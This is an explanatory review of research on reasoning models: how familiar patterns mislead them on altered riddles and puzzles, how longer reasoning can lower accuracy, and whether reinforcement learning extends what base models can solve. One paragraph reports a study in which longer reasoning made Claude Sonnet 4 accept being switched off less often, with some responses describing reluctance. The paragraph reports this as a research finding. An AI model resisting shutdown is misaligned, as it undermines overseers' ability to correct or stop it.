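A familiar pattern here is one that occurs often in the training text. Longer reasoning lets a model handle rare versions of tasks that earlier models often got wrong. But it doesn't reliably stop a model from mistaking a new problem for a well-known one that it resembles, and in some tests models made that mistake more often with longer reasoning. A model can therefore abandon its first answer and still end with a familiar one.

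### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 on ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. The decoding rule is the same whether the message is ordinary or strange, but o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable as a piece of text and only 47% when it was highly improbable. It also tended to do better on probable answers when reversing lists of words, decoding Pig Latin and swapping words within a sequence. It used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

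o1 did much better than its predecessors on rare kinds of task. Earlier models were far worse at making an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first. o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores that high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also did better on the common 13-place cipher than on the rare 12-place one, except when the message was highly probable. On acronyms it used far more tokens for the rare version, although its accuracy was almost the same, so longer reasoning may have made up for the unfamiliarity.

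Bayes' rule suggests why reasoning might reduce the pull of probable answers without removing it:

final odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose an ordinary word is 200 times as common as an odd one (the figures here are invented). The model decodes the word letter by letter and gets the odd one, but it sometimes makes mistakes, so this result favors the odd word by only 50 to 1. The ordinary word is still more likely, by 200/50, or 4 to 1. If more careful work raises the evidence to 1,000 to 1, the odd word becomes more likely, by 5 to 1. Familiarity would stop mattering entirely only if the model never made mistakes.

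McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise because o1 favours probable text as it writes each token, or because it favours chains of thought that end in plausible answers. Using an ordinary computer program for the decoding might avoid both problems.

Scores from 2024 don't indicate how often current models fail at ciphers. More recent experiments have mostly used problems that look like famous ones but have different answers. Familiar wording still strongly affected most of the 2026 models tested this way, at least with thinking off, but one model was largely unaffected.

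### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The usual answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 riddles with nearly identical questions that have no trick. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people answered six questions each.

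| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on questions altered to remove the trick, and 90.8% of their errors on those questions came from inventing one. The models looked for a trick on 49.7% of the altered questions, compared with 11.6% for people. Many of the questions end by asking how something is possible, which invites a clever answer, but this wording doesn't by itself explain the difference, because people read it too.

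Memory explains at least part of the models' success on the real riddles. Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version.

The answers were close to immediate, since the prompt asked for a definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used its thinking mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. Any hidden reasoning under those defaults would matter most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception among the nine models, which got 91% right across both kinds of question and took most of the altered riddles literally.

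### The same kind of test with thinking on

A person with time to reread the altered riddle would presumably notice that Monday is three days after Friday. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether thinking helps models notice such changes. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 competition maths problems, each with an added condition that changes the answer, and 80 puzzles altered to make the solution trivial.

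One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, whose numbers grow in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The altered version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and worked out the usual sequence. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Jang and colleagues took their examples from Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3.

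The researchers then compared models with thinking turned off and on, or an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from it. They ran each question 16 times.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | Altered AIME maths, off | Altered AIME maths, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
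| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.5% | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

The two Qwen3 models did clearly worse with thinking, and Claude did worse with it on the puzzles. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance. In one pair, the reasoning model did better on the puzzles, with QwQ-32B scoring 38.4% and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scoring 30.2%.

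All the models had instructions to reason step by step, whether thinking was on or off. The table therefore compares short written solutions with long ones and doesn't show how well the models would do without written steps.

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B often registered how a puzzle had been altered but then reasoned its way back to the standard version, so careless reading doesn't explain its results. Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the start of each response took the altered condition into account. Qwen3-32B's responses did so in 96% of runs with thinking on and 84% with thinking off. In those runs, it reached the right answer only 38% of the time with thinking on, compared with 74% with thinking off.

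To follow this drift, the researchers converted each paragraph of a response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They checked whether the paragraph was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one, and calculated

contamination = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

Contamination is the share of a response's paragraphs that are closer to the original solution, so a response with nine such paragraphs out of 20 scores 45%. Contamination below about 40% made little difference to accuracy, but above that level accuracy dropped sharply. In reasoning models' wrong responses, the share of contaminated paragraphs rose as the response went on.

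Some of this behaviour is more reasonable than it looks, because people who type out a famous problem with one odd condition have often made a mistake. A helpful assistant might well answer the question they meant to ask. Jang and colleagues added hints that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow it as written. The best of three hints raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, about the same as its accuracy with thinking off, and the other two helped less. Treating the odd condition as a mistake may therefore account for a good part of the gap, though it hardly explains the Tower of Hanoi case.

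### Rules that contradict convention

A problem can also state openly that a familiar rule no longer applies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite maths problems in this way. In one, subtraction comes before multiplication. To evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0, one then has to calculate

3 × (0 − 2) = −6
−6 / (0 − 2) = 3

In one problem, the model multiplied first, as schools teach, and got −2/−2 = 1. In another, average speed was defined as time divided by distance, but the model divided distance by time as usual.

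The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on maths problems, then tested them on ordinary problems and rewritten ones. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, got 74.8% of the ordinary problems right and 41.2% of the rewritten ones. The smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning is too strong, since the larger model still applied the strange rule correctly on two problems in five. They support the conclusion with worked examples but give no count of how many wrong answers matched the conventional rule. Some errors may have come from the difficulty of applying an unfamiliar rule, which would slow people down too. About 5% of the rewritten problems that three human checkers examined had no valid solution. The drop can't be attributed to reinforcement learning,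 because the researchers didn't test the models on the rewritten problems before that training.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained the same two models on 2,000 very similar problems, then tested them on problems progressively less like the training problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised accuracy by 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lowered it by 2.5 points on the least similar. There were only 80 problems at each level of similarity, so the loss amounts to two problems, but the smaller model showed the same decline.

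Longer reasoning can also overcome a familiar rule. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, which is mainly about the loss of variety in trained models' solutions, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that the first word of a chain of thought strongly affects what follows. They studied small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When they made the chain begin with "Okay", the model tended to check its work and backtrack, whereas with "To" it usually worked straight through to an answer.

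One question asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and each place is worth seven times the one to its right. Left to itself, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters mentioned carrying in base 7 but answered 116, which is the sum in ordinary base 10. With "Okay" as the first word, it converted the numbers:

66 in base 7 = 6 × 7 + 6 = 48
50 in base 7 = 5 × 7 + 0 = 35
48 + 35 = 83 = 1 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 6, or 146 in base 7

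It then added the numbers again directly in base 7 as a check. On questions of this kind, making the models backtrack raised performance by up to 60%.

The same treatment made the models worse at naming capital cities. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model began with "The", it correctly gave Athens as the capital of Greece. When it began with "Okay", it wrote several paragraphs of doubts and invented facts and settled on Thessaloniki. This is probably because a capital has to be remembered, whereas a sum can be worked out and checked. Once the model has recalled "Athens", further text adds no information about Greece and creates more chances for the model to change its answer to a wrong one.

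By default, these models tended to deliberate over the capitals and work straight through the base-7 sums, which was roughly the opposite of what would have helped.

### Longer chains or harder problems?

Comparing long chains of thought with short ones can be misleading because models write more about harder problems. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and uses 5,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. The long chains have lower accuracy, but they could still be helping if the model would have got only 20% of the hard questions right by stopping at 500 tokens.

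Comparing several responses to the same question keeps difficulty constant, but it doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. To test causation, researchers have to control the length themselves.

Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B by ending its thinking at a fixed number of tokens and making it answer.

| Limit on thinking | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
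|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

More thinking improved accuracy on the original problems but lowered it on the altered ones. The model got about half of the altered problems right when it had to stop after 2,000 tokens, but fewer than a third when it could finish. Many runs must therefore have been able to give a correct answer early on and then moved to a wrong one. The altered problems may need fewer steps, which would explain why stopping early did so little harm, but not why continuing lowered accuracy. A short limit would not fix this, because it more than halves accuracy on the original problems.

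*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and imposed reasoning lengths in the same experiments. In one task, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, and all the models got nearly every question of this kind right with little or no reasoning.

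Gema and colleagues let the models choose how much to write, then ranked five responses to each question by length. When the questions contained five distracting statements, about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest responses were correct, compared with 30% of its longest. But R1's accuracy did not fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, so its long responses were probably more a result of distraction than a cause of it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% under both methods, so extra reasoning does seem to have made it somewhat less accurate. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady when the researchers set its effort level.

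These effects are hard to find. Gema and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with longer reasoning on standard sets of school arithmetic problems, and had to design new tasks to produce one. Token limits also had no reliable effect on the cognitive biases Kraishan measured.

Another of their tasks tested the effect of familiarity more directly, using trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and R1 got worse at these questions as they reasoned for longer. They typically began by noting that the question resembled the birthday paradox or another well-known problem, then applied the complicated solution that the real paradox needs.

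Adding irrelevant sentences to these questions tended to make the models more accurate, most of all o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the extra sentences hid the questions' resemblance to the paradox. Irrelevant material had made Claude and R1 worse at counting fruit, so the improvement here is fairly good evidence that the models had answered wrongly because they recognised the paradox.

### From one plausible idea to another

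In the examples so far, the familiar pattern was a standard solution. Gema and colleagues also tested judgement from incomplete information by asking models to predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. In the real data, study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with grades, while sleep had almost none. The researchers calculated how closely Claude Opus 4's predictions followed each fact when it had no examples to learn from.

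| | Actual grades | Predictions with no reasoning | Predictions with the most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Without reasoning, the model sensibly gave most weight to study. With reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep, and the correlation between its predictions and the actual grades fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

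Gema and colleagues describe this as a shift from reasonable priors to spurious features that worsens as reasoning lengthens. But in their figures, most of the shift seems to happen as soon as the model reasons at all. The correlation with study hours dropped from 0.43 to 0.30 at the smallest reasoning budget and to 0.25 at the next, and then hardly moved. The effect also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini showed a similar loss of accuracy when the researchers controlled the budget, but Qwen3-32B improved.

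Reasoning did move Claude Opus 4 away from its immediate answer here. But the idea that well-rested students get better grades is also familiar, and it must appear often in the training text as advice. The model seems to have replaced one common belief with another that was less useful for these students.

Giving the model sixteen examples of other students with their grades largely solved the problem. The correlation between its predictions and study hours was then 0.88 without reasoning and 0.84 with the most reasoning. In its chains of thought, the model looked for the most similar students among the examples and based its predictions on them.

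Reasoning may therefore be more useful when the prompt supplies evidence to reason about. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which models sampled from a set of buttons and then had to identify the biased one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With extended reasoning, all eight model configurations made good use of additional samples, and their success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points as the evidence accumulated. This gain was 37 points larger than without reasoning and 29 points larger than with an ordinary chain of thought. Without extended reasoning, many models stayed close to chance however much evidence they had.

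Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off, a question with neither evidence to weigh nor a correct answer. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. With no reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference, while its long responses often described reluctance but expressed doubt that the reluctance was real. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for R1. Longer reasoning moved Sonnet 4 further from its immediate answers, but the new answers may have been just as familiar, because machines that would rather not be switched off are common in science fiction.

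### Do long chains make the same mistake every time?

If reasoning kept leading a model back to one familiar solution, the model's errors should be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent errors are by dividing them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance
incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 14 every time has a bias of 4, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 16 and an incoherence of 1. Both models have an average squared error of 16. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation based on probabilities.

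The researchers collected at least 30 responses to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Errors were most incoherent on the questions that drew the longest reasoning. Those questions were generally harder, so this pattern alone is weak evidence about the effect of length. The researchers therefore also split the responses to each question into a longer and a shorter half. On the science questions of GPQA, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The same was true of programming tasks when they split the attempts by the number of actions the model took.

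By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. As with R1 and the fruit, an unusually long response seems to be a sign that the model is struggling, but asking for more reasoning doesn't produce the same inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct errors.

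Models can keep returning to the Fibonacci sequence on an altered puzzle and still make scattered errors on other questions. Each altered puzzle resembles a famous one, whose solution is a tempting wrong answer. Most GPQA questions presumably have no famous counterpart, so when a model gets one wrong, there is no single wrong answer it is likely to give.

Averaging several independent responses divides the variance by the number of responses, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini, but it doesn't reduce bias. Averaging should therefore help with an ordinary hard question. But if a model mistakes a puzzle for a similar, famous one in nearly every run, additional runs will mostly repeat the mistake.

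### Going over the same ground

A long chain of thought may also contain few new ideas. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides R1's reasoning into stages, based on 400 chains from four kinds of task:

1. R1 restates the problem and what it has to find.
2. It breaks the problem into parts and works through them to a first answer. This is usually the longest stage.
3. It reconsiders that work, often several times, with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively".
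4. It declares itself confident and gives a final answer.

The chains differed in length mainly because of the third stage. In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the problem is to find the total number of bolts. R1 quickly computed 2 + 1 = 3. It then checked whether "half that much" referred to the blue fibre and concluded that it did. It looked for another reading, went back over the problem and got 3 again. It then tested whether the phrase might mean half of the total, rejected that reading and got 3 a third time.

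*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls this repeated reconsideration rumination. People checking their work keep track of how confident they are and use that to decide whether to change their approach, whereas R1 often re-examined a point it had just confirmed. R1 also usually went straight to breaking the problem down, while people often start with a quick guess. Some of its human-sounding habits may come from its training examples, which DeepSeek's staff filtered and partly corrected by hand.

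A model can reconsider a problem without repeating itself. Tasks on which R1 spent a long time reconsidering didn't always have a high rate of rumination, and solving the altered riddles requires rereading a phrase. In the robe problem, though, all of R1's later passes started from the same breakdown into blue and white fibre. The number of tokens in a chain is therefore a poor measure of how far the model has moved from its first approach. R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all did best at some intermediate length, although gpt-oss reasons in a very different style from the other two.

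## Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond what its base model could reach?

In most experiments on open models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more reliable at producing solutions that its base model already found occasionally. A few studies report that training also solved problems the base model had failed hundreds of times. Some of those gains may have come from a teacher's worked solutions, or from answers no longer being cut off by the length limit. On long problems, greater reliability is hard to distinguish from new ability, because a modest improvement at every step can turn a practically impossible solution into a likely one.

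### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers usually compare a trained model with its base model using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. They therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets one right. There are six ways to choose two of the four, and three of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

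When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. A large k reveals solutions that a model finds only rarely. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries, but in 256 tries the chance is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92

The share of problems that a model solves at least once is its coverage.

### Base models catch up

The best-known comparison is by Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025. They took three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and compared each with a version trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on six sets of maths problems, with k as high as 1,024 on the hardest, and ran smaller comparisons on programming and on questions about images.

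The trained models scored higher at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its coverage as training went on.

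| Training steps | 821 held-out problems, k = 1 | Held-out problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled on the held-out problems, while coverage fell by about five points, or some 43 problems, mostly in the later stages. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all finished slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did on the held-out problems, but never by more than about six problems. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large k. Short training seems to leave coverage about the same, and longer training of this kind reduces it.

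A model might also get an answer right by luck in a thousand attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without any reasoning, and the curves looked much the same. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model solved seven of these, and for five it wrote at least one sound chain of thought (a sixth was unclear). The trained model did so for four of the six it solved. These are small numbers, but the programming tests showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

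Even a chain of reasoning that looks sound can depend partly on luck. One AIME problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four listed items. In a response that the paper presents as correct, the base model first got a negative number of residents, noticed that this was impossible and started again. It eventually set up the right equation but got two sums wrong, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both were 100 too low, so the errors cancelled when the model subtracted one from the other, and it reached the right answer, 73.

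A base model's coverage may also come from memorised answers. In 2025 Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave a maths version of Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the question for more than half of them, so it had probably seen many of the problems in training. If a base model can sometimes recall an answer, its coverage will be high and reinforcement learning will appear to add little. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama showed the same pattern of coverage, as did models tested on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025.

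### Making a rare solution routine

Many researchers describe these results as sharpening, meaning that training moves probability towards good solutions that the base model already produces. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole solution with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the probability becomes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The model now usually solves a problem it used to solve 12% of the time, though it has learned no new step. Its coverage hasn't changed either, because the base model was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 tries.

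The same arithmetic gives a different result for longer solutions. If a solution takes fifty steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, it would succeed about once in 55 million attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 61% of attempts. In practice, the trained model has therefore gone beyond the base model, even though the base model usually gets each step right. GRPO learns only from problems a model sometimes solves, so training on the fifty-step problem couldn't produce this reliability, but training on shorter problems that use the same steps could. So Yue and colleagues' finding is most likely to hold for problems like theirs, whose solutions are short enough for a base model to complete sometimes.

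Sharpening can also mean, more literally, making likely responses even likelier. Power sampling does this without training by raising the probability of every possible response to some power and rescaling. With a power of 4, a response that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. That helps if the likelier response is correct and hurts if it is wrong. Earlier studies had reported that power sampling produced much of the gain that reinforcement learning does.

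Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on harder problems. They removed known duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training set, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling improved the base model a little on MATH500, but on AIME it did no better than always choosing the most likely next token. It also made the model repeat itself and reach its length limit more often.

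They then let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at only about 4% of positions.

| Method | AIME accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's own first choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
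| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Starting the base model's answers with a single word that the trained model typically opens with recovered a third of the gain. The rest depended mostly on later tokens that the base model didn't rank as most likely. So training does more than amplify the base model's most likely outputs, because the reward depends on which answers are correct. But a token that isn't the most likely may well be the second most likely, and the experiment doesn't show how many of these tokens the base model would have produced in a few hundred attempts.

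### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher just because it reaches an answer before its token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each had started as a reasoning model and then had further reinforcement learning. Yang gave every model and its starting version eight attempts at problems in physics and maths, and divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

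- finishing, the gain from answering within the limit more often
- reliability, the gain from being right more often once finished
- reach, the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that advantage disappeared when the starting models had more tokens. On the problems where the trained models had gained most from finishing at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the starting models' accuracy from 44% to 80%, compared with the 68% the trained models had scored at 4,000. Reliability on physics rose in all sixteen trained models whose starting versions already finished within the training limit at least 93% of the time.

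Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. When Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions, only five of these successes (3.5%) held up.

Using only eight attempts makes the result stronger, because so few attempts tend to exaggerate how many new problems training has made solvable. A problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time will usually go unsolved in eight attempts and count as out of its reach. The choice of starting models is a bigger limitation than the number of attempts, because these models had already learned to write long chains of thought, mostly by imitating stronger models. Yang therefore measured what a final stage of reinforcement learning adds, and a run that starts from a raw base model might add more.

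### Longer training and a little help

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on tasks that included maths, code, science questions and logic puzzles. To keep training stable, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy. On some tasks, the trained model outperformed the starting model however many attempts both had, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. On some maths tasks, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts stayed flat or fell.

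Yang tested a later version of this model, and on physics the whole gain at its 8,000-token training limit came from finishing more problems. When Yang counted only problems that both models finished, reliability also improved somewhat. This doesn't contradict the puzzle results, since Yang tested only physics and maths. Text about competition maths is plentiful, so a base model's training data probably includes most of the methods it needs. An unfamiliar puzzle leaves more for reinforcement learning to add.

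In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported larger gains. They ran three rounds of training on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each round went as follows:

1. The model made 256 attempts at every training problem, which showed which problems it solved rarely or never.
2. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.
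3. The model then trained with GRPO on problems at a suitable level of difficulty.

The worked solutions were meant to lead to some correct attempts that GRPO could reward. With them, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After training, the models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

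These figures probably overstate what reinforcement learning achieved. Some of the gain may have come from the worked solutions, and the study has no comparison with models that received those solutions but skipped the GRPO stage. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had better coverage than its base model at every k, so imitation alone can extend a model's reach.

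The scores before training are also strangely low. Cai and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 0% on the 2024 AIME, but DeepSeek reported 86% for the same model. They don't say how long the answers could be. If a short limit cut off most of the reasoning, many of the "unsolved" problems were ones the model didn't have room to finish, and training may have taught the models to write less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they count 86 unsolved problems, although their pass@256 scores imply about 53.

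Even without these difficulties, 256 failures are good evidence only that the model's chance of success on each attempt is below about 1.2%, as Cai and colleagues calculate, so the problem may still be within its reach. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256. If sharpening raises its success rate to 1%, it will probably succeed at least once in the next 256 attempts, and the problem will count as newly solvable.

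### Why training loses rare solutions

The small groups of attempts used in training can also explain why coverage shrinks. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a diagnosis from July 2026, concentrates on problems that a base model solves less than a tenth of the time but would probably solve in a few hundred tries. If the chance of a correct attempt is 1%, a group of eight contains no correct attempt

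0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

of the time. GRPO then learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile it keeps adjusting the same network on easier problems, which makes the model's habits more uniform, and the rare solution may become too unlikely to appear before training has ever rewarded it.

The reasoning is plausible, but the paper's experiments support it only weakly. The paper's scores for the base model and one of its three GRPO runs match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal on both benchmarks, although it describes them as new measurements. It also reports that GRPO lost 654 of these borderline problems but only 201 problems in total, which can't both be true of the same set.

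Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analysed a related case in which a problem has a common correct method and a rare one. Let μ be the chance that an attempt is correct by any method, τ the chance that it is correct by the rare method, and N the size of the group. The probability that GRPO learns from the group without seeing the rare method is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

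The subtracted terms remove groups whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, since those give no training signal. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.01, the chance that a group gives a training signal but misses the rare method is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. The risk is highest for medium-sized groups, and eight is a common size. Tiny groups do little damage because they often give no signal, while very large ones usually include the rare method but take much more compute.

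Losing a rare method does no harm on a problem that the common method also solves, but it matters if only the rare method works on some other problem.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of shrinking coverage, which also occurs when models learn by imitation. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models to find a path through a branching graph. In one version of the training data, the path ran forwards from the start, so the model had to choose a branch at the first step with nothing to show which was right. With further training, pass@1 improved, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. The models became very confident in their choice of branch, even when it was wrong. In the other version, the path ran backwards from the target, which left no choice to make, and coverage stayed nearly perfect. Reinforcement learning produced the same contrast. On this evidence, coverage falls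 when training makes a model commit to one option without a reason for preferring it.

### Keeping rare solutions

Plyusov and colleagues proposed a small change to GRPO. They multiply each attempt's advantage by

(1 − share of the group that is correct)^γ

where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, a group with seven correct attempts out of eight has only an eighth of its usual influence, and a group with two correct keeps three-quarters. Training therefore pushes less on problems the model has nearly mastered. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, average pass@256 on maths rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and accuracy on a single attempt held steady or improved. Two variants of GRPO gained 3.2 and 3.6 points. The change doesn't require any extra attempts.

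Another approach is to ask the model for a different method. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, found that Qwen2.5 models tend to use one strategy on a given problem even when they are capable of others. When every attempt had failed, telling the model to use another strategy produced a correct solution more often than the same number of further attempts without that instruction. With such instructions built into training, the models solved 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO. The GRPO baseline was weak, raising the largest model's average maths score by less than a point. But the result complicates every comparison between base and trained models, because a base model's coverage depends on the prompt as well as the number of attempts, and one standard prompt may understate what it can do.

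Changing the training data also helps preserve coverage. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on solutions to school maths problems, half in ordinary language and half in code. Coverage dropped sharply as training continued when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when every problem came with both.

Some of the lost solutions can be recovered after training. Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the coverage by making models vary the opening words of their solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model began 16 solutions to a problem in only about three different ways, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. The mixture of the two models, which took only 4% of its tokens from the trained one, solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at k = 256, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The mixture takes more compute because both models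 have to run at every token, but it shows that higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage.

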